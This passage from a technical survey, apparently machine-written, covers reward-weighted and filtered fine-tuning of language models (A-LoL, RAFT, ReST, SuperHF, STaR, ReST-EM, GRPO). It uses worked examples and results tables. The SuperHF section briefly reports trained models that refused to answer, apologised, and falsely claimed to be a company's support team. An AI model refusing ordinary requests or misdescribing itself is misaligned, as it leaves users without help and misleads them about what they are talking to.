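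The importance weight is approximate because it assumes that the reference model produced the training responses. In the main experiment, a much larger model produced them, and the reference model had learned to imitate it. The weight therefore measures how far the model has moved since the start of training, but doesn't correct for the difference between the reference model and the larger one.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

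Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each conversation has two possible final responses and a label showing which one people preferred. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 143,000 conversations. DPO used both responses, while the other methods in the table used only the preferred one. A-LoL also discarded about a third of the preferred responses.

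A reward model larger than the one used in training scored the results. The table gives averages over three runs. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences.

| Training | Reward | Average length | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
| Cross-entropy | 51.9 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
| Weighted by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 | 0.622 |
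| A-LoL without importance weight | 56.4 | 40.7 | 0.651 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
| A-LoL with a weight for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty instead | 57.9 | 44.0 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 0.503 |

Weighting by reward scored 2.9 points higher than plain cross-entropy. Switching to advantages and discarding responses with negative ones added another 1.6 points, and the importance weight added another 0.9. No run discarded the same responses and weighted the rest equally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of discarding responses from the effect of weighting the rest.

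DPO earned the highest reward, but its responses were over 50% longer than A-LoL's and less varied. Length explains part of the difference in variety, since longer texts repeat more phrases, but not all of it, because the reference model's responses were shorter than DPO's and even less varied. For comparison, the preferred responses in the test set had a variety of 0.773.

DPO's responses earned a higher reward, but judges did not find them more helpful. Human judges chose A-LoL's response over the dataset's preferred one in 53.5% of cases and the dataset's in 30.7%. For DPO, the figures were 47.8% and 42.8%. Each method had fewer than 140 comparisons, so the difference in wins between the methods could be due to chance. The gap was larger when GPT-4 judged about 250 comparisons per method, with A-LoL winning 53.8% and DPO 41.2%.

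A second experiment used Reddit replies, and the reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. The version with token-level weights reached 3.28 after training on upvoted replies and 3.18 after training on downvoted ones. Plain cross-entropy on the upvoted replies reached 2.95. A-LoL discarded 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones.

Baheti and colleagues take this as evidence that A-LoL can extract useful training data from a bad source. But the source was not very bad by these five scores, since the reference model trained on downvoted replies scored 2.87, only 0.06 less than the one trained on upvoted replies.

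### Where graded weights beat a cut-off

Mukherjee and colleagues compared weighting with filtering more directly, on conversations with several turns. They start from the lower bound on expected reward that also justifies the filter. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's turns $a_t$ and the other speaker's turns. The latter don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient and leave the loss

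$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Refit}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, \text{conversation so far})\Big]$$

in which the reward for the whole conversation multiplies every turn of the model. They call this method Refit.

A second version, Swift, subtracts the average reward of several conversations about the same task from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. For the three translations above, this gives weights of 1, 0 and −1. The lower bound no longer holds when a weight is negative. Mukherjee and colleagues instead prove a limit on the resulting error, but that limit can be very large if the model moves far from the one that produced the log.

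The experiment used 500 tasks generated from each of six datasets, including school science questions (ARC), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), database questions (CoSQL) and maths tutoring (MathDial). A Llama model with 8 billion parameters worked through each task three times, each time in a three-step conversation. GPT-4o scored each conversation, and its overall score was the reward. All the methods trained on the same log. The filtering method was STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring conversations.

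| Accuracy (%) | ARC | MMLU | CoSQL | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7 | 27.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Filter | 69.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 10.7 |
| Refit | 78.9 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 6.0 |
| Swift | 79.9 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 9.7 |
| DPO | 64.7 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 21.0 |

The ARC and MMLU models wrote out their reasoning in a marked section, and the other two did not. Swift had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 tests, which covered both modes on all six datasets. On ARC and MMLU the weighted methods beat the filter by about 10 points, or 1.9 to 2.8 standard errors of the difference. On CoSQL the gap could easily be chance. On MathDial the filter did better than Refit, and DPO did about twice as well as any of them.

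These methods were trained to maximise GPT-4o's ten-point score, however, not accuracy. On that score, Refit beat the filter by 0.45 on ARC and by less on MMLU and MathDial, but did slightly worse on CoSQL. On MMLU, the starting model scored higher (5.87) than either weighted method (5.59), even though its accuracy was far lower. The starting model's 28% accuracy on MMLU is close to guessing, so it probably often failed to state its answer in the expected form. Some of the gains in accuracy may therefore come from learning the format.

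These results support a limited case for graded weights. Weights can help when the log is small, since a cut-off would shrink it further, and when a middling output is worth imitating to some degree. Weighting also avoids having to choose a threshold. When nearly all rewards are close together and far from zero, plain weights hardly distinguish between outputs, and a baseline or a filter is a better choice. More recently, *DRIFT* applied weighted fine-tuning to multi-turn conversations sampled from a fixed model and matched or beat reinforcement learning.

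The pattern is similar with fresh samples. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared fine-tuning on the best of several responses with a loss that keeps all of them and weights each by the exponential of its advantage. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with reference responses:

| | Best response only | Weighted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, wins | 98.1% | 98.3% |
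| Helpfulness, wins | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| Harmlessness, wins | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Summaries, average length | 409 characters | 250 characters |

Weighting did clearly better than discarding on helpfulness and made little difference elsewhere, though it matched discarding on summaries with much shorter text. The grading may not explain all of this, because the weights used by He and colleagues include another factor, which shrinks when a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model and so discourages any drift from that model.

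### How hard to push bad outputs down

A negative weight directly lowers the probability of a bad output, which a filter or a small positive weight does not do, but it is riskier with logged data than with fresh samples. In on-policy training, a bad output is rarely sampled again once it has become unlikely, so training stops lowering its probability. A log contains the same bad output on every pass through the data, and each pass lowers its probability further.

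Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how large a baseline to subtract from each reward in this situation. They proved that the policy improves if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. In their experiments with language models on reasoning tasks, emphasising good outputs more than bad ones also worked better when the data were off-policy. Lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the weights of the three translations to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, so the push against the poor translation is only a third as strong as the push towards the good one.

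DPO uses bad outputs through pairs. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the reward of an output equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible outputs, but it is the same for every output of a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. DPO puts this difference into an ordinary classification loss, the last row of the first table, which trains the model to tell the preferred output from the other one. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found a way to do without pairs. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so $Z$ becomes a known constant, $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The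 loss for a single scored output is then a squared error:

$$\Big(q - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

This loss gives each output a fixed target probability. If the three translations have quantiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the good one should become 3.7 times as likely as it was, the middling one 15 times less likely and the poor one about 800 times less likely. Once the poor translation reaches its target, training stops lowering its probability.

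DPO sets no such target, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs. It pushes them apart even when both are good, and Matrenok and colleagues note that it often lowers the probability of both. One remedy is to add back the filter's loss, which is cross-entropy on the correct responses. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a variant of DPO that does this, and describes its results on reasoning as promising compared with plain DPO.

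Using the bad outputs made a large difference in some tests. Matrenok and colleagues started with a model that had an average pass rate of 20.9% on LeetCode programming problems. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered the rate to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%.

A filter also depends heavily on the quality of the best outputs in the log. When Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the preferred answers in a dataset from a stronger model, its win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 18.1% to 23.0%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers from a weaker dataset lowered it from 18.1% to 9.8%. DPO can have the same limit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the preferred responses stay fixed while the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO is almost equivalent to fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

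These losses require more information than a filter does. DPO needs two outputs for each prompt, a judgment of which is better, and the reference model's probability for each. QRPO can use a single output, but Matrenok and colleagues also sampled 1 to 20 reference outputs per prompt and scored them all with a reward function. eBay's log has one translation per title, so it contains no pairs for DPO. To use QRPO, the company would have to ask shoppers to rate more translations of each title or rely on a reward model, and the one trained on its star ratings was unreliable.

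## How did the conversion become a training loop for language models?

The eBay researchers could filter their log, which came from an older system, only once. To get ratings for the new model's translated titles, they would have had to put the model online and wait for shoppers to score them. A reward model or a verifier removes this wait because it can score outputs about as fast as a model can write them. An engineer can therefore filter one batch of outputs, train on it, sample a second batch from the improved model and filter again, so each round produces a new log.

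Fresh logs from the current model ease two limits of the 2018 conversion. An improved model produces good outputs more often, and the filtered loss tracks the expected reward best on the current model's own samples. Scoring also takes little enough compute that the model can write many outputs for the same prompt, so the filter can compare them with each other.

Several research groups built training loops of this kind in 2022 and 2023. The loops all alternate between sampling and supervised training. They differ mainly in how they filter the samples and in which weights each round of training starts from.

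### RAFT step by step

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is the plainest version. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, repeated three steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses by cross-entropy, then go back to step 1.

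The main experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each round used 2,048 prompts and made two training passes over the kept responses. With $K = 32$, the model wrote 65,536 responses per round, and the filter kept 2,048. The reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds. By then the model had written up to 786,000 responses and trained on fewer than 25,000 of them.

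RAFT has no reward threshold, because the scores of a typical reward model don't mean the same thing for different prompts. Such a model learns from pairs of responses to one prompt, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Suppose three responses to a question about greenhouses score 3.1, 2.9 and 2.7, and three responses to a question about shoplifting score 0.4, −0.3 and −1.5. A threshold of 2 keeps all the greenhouse responses and none of the shoplifting responses. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt selects the ones that scored 3.1 and 0.4.

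Ranking also cancels any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Dong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards, in one case with an extra bias for a fifth of the prompts. RAFT's true reward stayed close to its level without noise, while PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower true reward. Their PPO setup sampled only one response per prompt, so it could not cancel the bias by comparing responses to the same prompt.

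But a ranking always puts one response first, even when every response is bad. If a model solves a maths problem 10% of the time and writes eight solutions, there is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong, and best-of-8 would still pick one for training. Loops for maths and code therefore use a pass/fail test. Ranking within a prompt also needs more samples, because it compares several responses to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues point out that where scores are comparable across prompts, an engineer can instead sample one response per prompt and keep the top-scoring fraction of the whole batch.

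### The arithmetic of best-of-K

How much better is the best of $K$ responses than an ordinary one? The reward scale is arbitrary, so it helps to work with quantiles. A response's quantile is the share of the model's possible responses to that prompt that score lower. If no two responses tie, the quantile of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All $K$ responses fall below a quantile $t$ with probability $t^K$, so the best one has an expected quantile of

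$$\int_0^1 t \cdot K t^{K-1}\, dt = \frac{K}{K+1}$$

On average, the best of eight responses ranks above 89% of what the model would write. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of $K$ responses beats a single new response at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, which is the same 89% when $K = 8$.

The KL divergence shows how far this selection moves the policy. Best-of-$K$ multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $t$ by $K t^{K-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is $\log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log t]$. For the best of $K$, the average of $\log t$ is $-1/K$, and the result is

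$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

| $K$ | Expected quantile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 |

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many earlier papers gave as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ however large $K$ is. At $K = 8$ it is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. The gap arises because the same output can appear more than once among the samples. The gap is at most $2K(K-1)$ times the probability of the model's most likely output, so the formula is nearly exact for long chat responses but can be far off for one-word answers.

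The four-output example from earlier falls in between. Outputs A to D had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Best-of-8 changes the probabilities to 0.004, 0.942, 0.028 and 0.026. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.97, at a KL divergence of 1.00.

Increasing $K$ has diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 64 samples takes eight times as much sampling but raises the expected quantile only from 0.89 to 0.98. Repeating the loop takes fewer samples, at least in theory. If the model learned to reproduce the best-of-8 distribution exactly, taking the best of eight of its new responses would be equivalent to taking the best of 64 responses from the original model. The two rounds would use 16 samples per prompt instead of 64. The drift would be about 3.17 nats either way.

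Real training falls well short of this. In Dong and colleagues' main run, the best-of-32 responses from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43. After all the rounds of training, the final model's responses to new prompts averaged 2.29, a large gain over the starting model's 0.77. Choosing the best of 32 responses from the starting model would have given higher rewards, but would have taken 32 times the computation for every question a user asks. Training does part of that computation before the model is used.

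A large difference in the quality of the first batch led to only a small difference in the final reward. Dong and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, where a higher setting makes outputs more varied. With $K = 8$, the starting model's best responses had an average reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0, because more varied sampling also produces more poor responses. The final models scored 2.20 and 2.14, and the one trained at the higher temperature wrote more varied text. Raising $K$ from 8 to 32 at a temperature of 0.85 increased the final reward from 2.18 to 2.33.

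### RAFT compared with PPO

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO from the same starting model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the dataset's preferred responses, so lower is better.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 1.87 | – | 154 |
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
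| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, $K = 32$ | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

Seven people judged responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. In the comparison with the first PPO model, they preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, and the rest were ties. In the comparison with the second, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 favoured RAFT by about two to one in both comparisons. RAFT's responses were about a quarter longer, and judges may have rewarded the extra detail.

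The comparison was uneven in an important way, because RAFT trained all the model's weights and PPO did not. PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the one in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts rewards. The researchers ran out of memory on their eight graphics cards, so they trained PPO with LoRA, which adjusts small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. RAFT samples, scores and trains at separate times, so it needs only one model in memory at a time. It also finished sooner, in 5 to 7 hours depending on $K$, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run.

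This is good evidence that RAFT is easier to run on modest hardware. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm learns more from the same rewards, which later researchers tested under more equal conditions. Even in this comparison, PPO had an advantage for small changes. RAFT's first rounds changed the model abruptly, so it gave the better balance of reward and perplexity only above a reward of about 1.85.

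### ReST: several filters for each batch of samples

Sampling can take most of the computing time in such a loop, and RAFT uses each batch for only one short round of training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used each batch several times. They worked on machine translation, the field where the conversion got its name, and scored translations with a learned quality metric that didn't need a human reference.

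ReST has an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, called Grow, the current model translates every training sentence many times, and the metric scores the translations. In the inner loop, called Improve, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises at each step. The thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each step starts from the previous step's model and uses a lower learning rate.

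The thresholds rise gradually because a strict filter leaves little data, and large models quickly overfit small datasets. A model that has already trained on the translations above 0.8 needs less training on those above 0.95. With pass/fail rewards, an inner loop that raises the threshold would have no purpose, since every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same outputs.

Gulcehre and colleagues also trained on the human reference translations that met the same threshold, to stop the model from drifting too far. For German–English, they sampled 100 translations of each sentence, or 16 million per batch.

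| Training (German–English) | Average reward (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Human references only | 70.9 |
| One batch of samples, no filter | 71.9 |
| One batch, four rising thresholds | 77.8 |
| Two batches, three thresholds on the second | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

The second row is a control like the one at eBay. Training on the model's own unfiltered translations added 1.0 point, and filtering them added another 5.9. The filtered run also trained for longer, which may account for part of the difference. Still, filtering seems to have produced most of the gain here, unlike at eBay.

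But the metric used to evaluate the models had also been used to filter their training data, and the independent evidence is less impressive. ReST left BLEU unchanged, although PPO lowered it by nearly 8 points. Human raters, scoring translations from 0 to 6, rated every version of ReST above the model trained on references alone, but they ranked the versions differently from the metric. A second Grow step raised the reward further, while human ratings were highest after one. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the metric becomes less reliable as the model's translations become less like those it was trained on. They suggest collecting new human ratings between rounds and retraining the metric on them.

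In side experiments, they tried a separate threshold for each sentence, which follows from RAFT's reasoning, and got much the same results as with one threshold for all. A translation metric probably has a more uniform scale than a chatbot's reward model, so the choice matters less. They also replaced cross-entropy with more elaborate offline losses, including GOLD, but cross-entropy gave the highest rewards. Putting the reward in the prompt brought no notable improvement over ordinary supervised training. However, human raters gave high scores to a model trained with a value estimate and a KL penalty in its loss, perhaps because the penalty kept the model from overfitting the metric.

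### SuperHF: a term that preserves variety

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, put a KL term directly into the supervised loss. Their model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model takes a single training step on

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Then it samples again. Because the samples come from a model only one step old, SuperHF is much closer to on-policy training than RAFT or ReST.

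The KL term reverses the order of the two models compared with RLHF. The penalty therefore becomes large when the trained model almost stops writing something that the original often wrote, which helps preserve variety.

SuperHF reached its highest rewards when it started from the raw LLaMA model without the KL term, but its responses became very similar. Mukobi and colleagues found models that apologised and refused to answer, claimed to belong to a technology company's support team, or ended every response with a platitude. With the KL term at $\beta = 0.35$, the reward was slightly lower, and the responses remained about as varied as the original model's.

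RAFT did not show this collapse. Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward before ranking. In one comparison, the strongest penalty lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and made little difference to perplexity or variety. The starting model probably explains part of the difference between the results, since RAFT began from a model that had already learned to answer questions. When Mukobi and colleagues began from an instruction-tuned model, they also got high rewards and varied responses across a wider range of $\beta$ values.

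The SuperHF paper reports that tuning PPO took months and hundreds of runs. In sweeps over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward, while 85% of the SuperHF runs did. With good settings, the two methods varied about equally between random seeds, so SuperHF's advantage was more in ease of tuning than in stability. SuperHF took about six times as long to train as PPO, whereas RAFT had been faster than PPO. SuperHF samples 16 responses for every training step, which is slow, while RAFT trains for many steps on each batch of samples.

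### STaR: hints for the problems a model can't solve

In maths, an engineer often has the correct answers but no worked solutions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a filtered loop to produce the missing reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten examples with written reasoning, then had it reason through thousands of problems in the same way. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was correct, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process.

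The model attempted each problem once per round, always choosing its most probable next token. Problems it failed added nothing to the training data, and the loop stopped improving once the model solved no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model a second try at each failed problem, with the correct answer marked in the prompt. For a question about where to put grapes just before checking out, the prompt would mark "grocery cart" as correct, and the model would only have to supply the reasoning. They removed the hint from the training example, so it looked as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

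The hint gets around the basic limit of filtering, because a model may readily write a plausible justification for an answer that it would almost never find unaided. But the result is no longer sampled from the model's answers to the question alone, so the argument that links filtering to the policy gradient doesn't cover it. In preliminary experiments applying *STaR*'s idea to later models, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues also found that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023).

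After 16 rounds, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on adding numbers of up to five digits to 89.5%. GPT-J had initially solved fewer than 1% of the two-digit problems. Training it on 10,000 sums without reasoning gave 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, which was 12.5 points higher than the same model fine-tuned to answer directly and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

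### ReST-EM: restarting from the base model

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems with pass/fail rewards and called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation. They dropped the rising thresholds and the human-written solutions. They also started each round of training from the original weights, as STaR does, and used the latest model only to write the training data. RAFT and ReST instead keep training the same weights, so the side effects of each round carry over into the next.

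"Beyond Human Data" tested the loop on PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. The training problems were 7,500 competition maths problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems from the introductory part of APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per maths problem or 64 per programming problem. A verifier checked the solutions, and at most ten correct ones per problem went into the training set.

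The cap of ten is a compromise between keeping every success and keeping an equal number for each problem. With 32 samples per problem and no cap, a problem with a pass rate of 0.8 would have eight times the influence of one with a pass rate of 0.1. The cap reduces this to about three times.

The loop improved accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. When the largest model answered each MATH problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, the loop raised its accuracy from 44.0% to 48.8%. The biggest gains came on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

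Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones. The human data had only one solution per problem, so Singh and colleagues tested whether quantity explained the difference. They took about 5,000 problems and trained once on a single human solution to each and once on a single model-written solution. The model-written solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself.

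On APPS itself, a ReST-style run that continued from the previous weights did about as well as one that restarted. But the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used for training. This comparison used one model and one pair of tasks, but it fits the idea that restarting limits side effects.

### When do further rounds stop helping?

On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To check whether repeating the rounds helped or only the number of samples mattered, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained once, which gave 40.3%. Three rounds therefore did better than one large round, but repeating the experiment might change the margin.

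On APPS, the second round made the model worse on both the APPS test problems and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising with every round on both APPS and MATH, so the loop was still optimizing its training objective. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. Each round samples new solutions to the same set of problems.

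ReST was limited instead by its learned metric. It had far more sentences to learn from, and its reward kept rising on new sentences, but human raters saw no benefit from a second Grow step. An engineer who wants more useful rounds should look for more problems to train on if the verifier is reliable, or for more human judgments of the latest outputs if the reward model is learned.

The table shows how the loops compare with the original conversion.

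| Method | Sampler | Filter | Starting weights in each round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2S at eBay | older production system, one output per title | average rating of five stars | the model to be improved | 1 |
| STaR | latest model, one attempt per problem and a second with a hint | correct answer | original model | 16 for addition |
| RAFT | latest model, 8 to 32 per prompt | highest reward for the prompt | latest model | 10 to 18 |
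| ReST | latest model, 25 to 1,000 per sentence | rising reward thresholds | latest model | 1 or 2 batches, up to 5 thresholds each |
| SuperHF | latest model, 16 per prompt | highest reward for the prompt | latest model, with a KL term towards the original | one per training step |
| ReST-EM | latest model, 32 or 64 per problem | correct, at most ten per problem | original model | up to 3 for maths, best after 1 for code |

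### The loop inside larger training pipelines

Companies soon combined filtering with reinforcement learning. Meta's 2023 chat model Llama 2 is an early example. As Beirami and colleagues describe it, Meta fine-tuned the model further on the best of several responses, a method Meta called rejection sampling. Early versions of the chat model used only this method, and the final version added PPO. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the responses, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected ones.

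Dong and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can gain more reward from training on a larger model's filtered responses than on its own. Training GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on its own filtered responses raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it on filtered responses from the larger LLaMA model raised the average to 0.74.

For its reasoning model R1, described in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek reversed Llama 2's order by filtering responses after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This model then wrote several responses to each reasoning prompt. DeepSeek kept the correct responses, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the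 original base model on all 800,000. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

R1 used filtered fine-tuning to transfer what one model had learned into a fresh copy of the base model, whereas earlier methods had used it as a substitute for reinforcement learning. This step also let the engineers remove unwanted habits and add other skills. STaR and ReST-EM also restart from the base model, but R1 drew its samples from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved.

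A filtered dataset can also combine several models. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model that recommends short videos, live streams, products and advertisements, and can write out its reasoning about a user's interests first. When the team trained it by reinforcement learning on all these domains together, reasoning first gave worse recommendations than answering directly, though it was consistently better when they trained on a single domain.

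The team therefore used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each domain, then combined the results in a single model. One of their two methods for combining them is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Filtering works well here because examples from different specialists can go into the same training set, however differently the specialists' weights have changed. The other method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, trains the combined model on its own outputs, with guidance from the specialists.

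Some newer methods still sample and filter outputs but no longer train the model to imitate them. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters sampled solutions by reward and uses the beginnings of selected ones as starting points. The model writes new endings, and GRPO, the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, trains it on those. On several coding benchmarks, this did better than both plain GRPO and a version of ReST that trains with DPO.

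## Does reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on filtered successes?

Reinforcement learning usually beats fine-tuning on filtered successes, by a margin that ranges from almost nothing to about eleven percentage points. The margin is smallest when filtered fine-tuning keeps drawing fresh samples for a large set of problems, and largest when it uses a single batch of samples for a small set. Filtering also makes a model's answers more alike, which hardly matters if the model gets one attempt at a problem but matters a lot if it gets a hundred and a program can pick out a correct one.

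Most of the evidence comes from maths problems whose answers a program can check. The reinforcement-learning method in these comparisons is usually GRPO.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards, and these predictions serve as its baseline. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so output $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

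$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This number multiplies the gradient of every token in the output. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability, and it usually adds a KL penalty to the loss.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. If correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of correct solutions.

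| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. This happens often. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight attempts right in 43% of groups. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), groups with only wrong answers are common early in training, and groups with only right answers become more common as the model improves.

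A pass/fail filter would give every correct solution in the table a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0. GRPO differs from this filter in three ways. It explicitly lowers the probability of failures. It compares outputs within a group, so a success on a problem that the model solved in one of eight attempts counts seven times as much as a success on a problem that it solved in seven of eight. It also draws new samples from the current model throughout training, whereas a filtered run may make several passes over one old batch.

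Fine-tuning on filtered successes can also draw new samples throughout training, as reinforcement learning does, and *DeepSeekMath* tested how much this helps. It trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on correct solutions from either the initial model or the current one. The two runs performed about equally at first, when the current model still resembled the initial one, but the run with fresh samples was clearly better later.

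DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, which made the method popular. Its results aren't clearly better than PPO's, though. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it doesn't need the second model that PPO does.

### An early win over RAFT

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT, the loop that fine-tunes on the best response to each prompt, with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). A reward model scored the responses. RLOO takes each response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

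If two responses to the same prompt score 3.0 and 2.9, RLOO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, both with a weight proportional to the 0.1 difference. RAFT trains only on the first, with full weight, and would do the same if the second had scored −5.

The experiments tested models of about 7 billion parameters on summarization and chat. GPT-4 judged whether each response beat the one in the dataset, and the table averages the win rates over three combinations of model and task.

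| Wins against the dataset's response | 2 samples per prompt | 4 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| RAFT | 56.1% | 59.5% |

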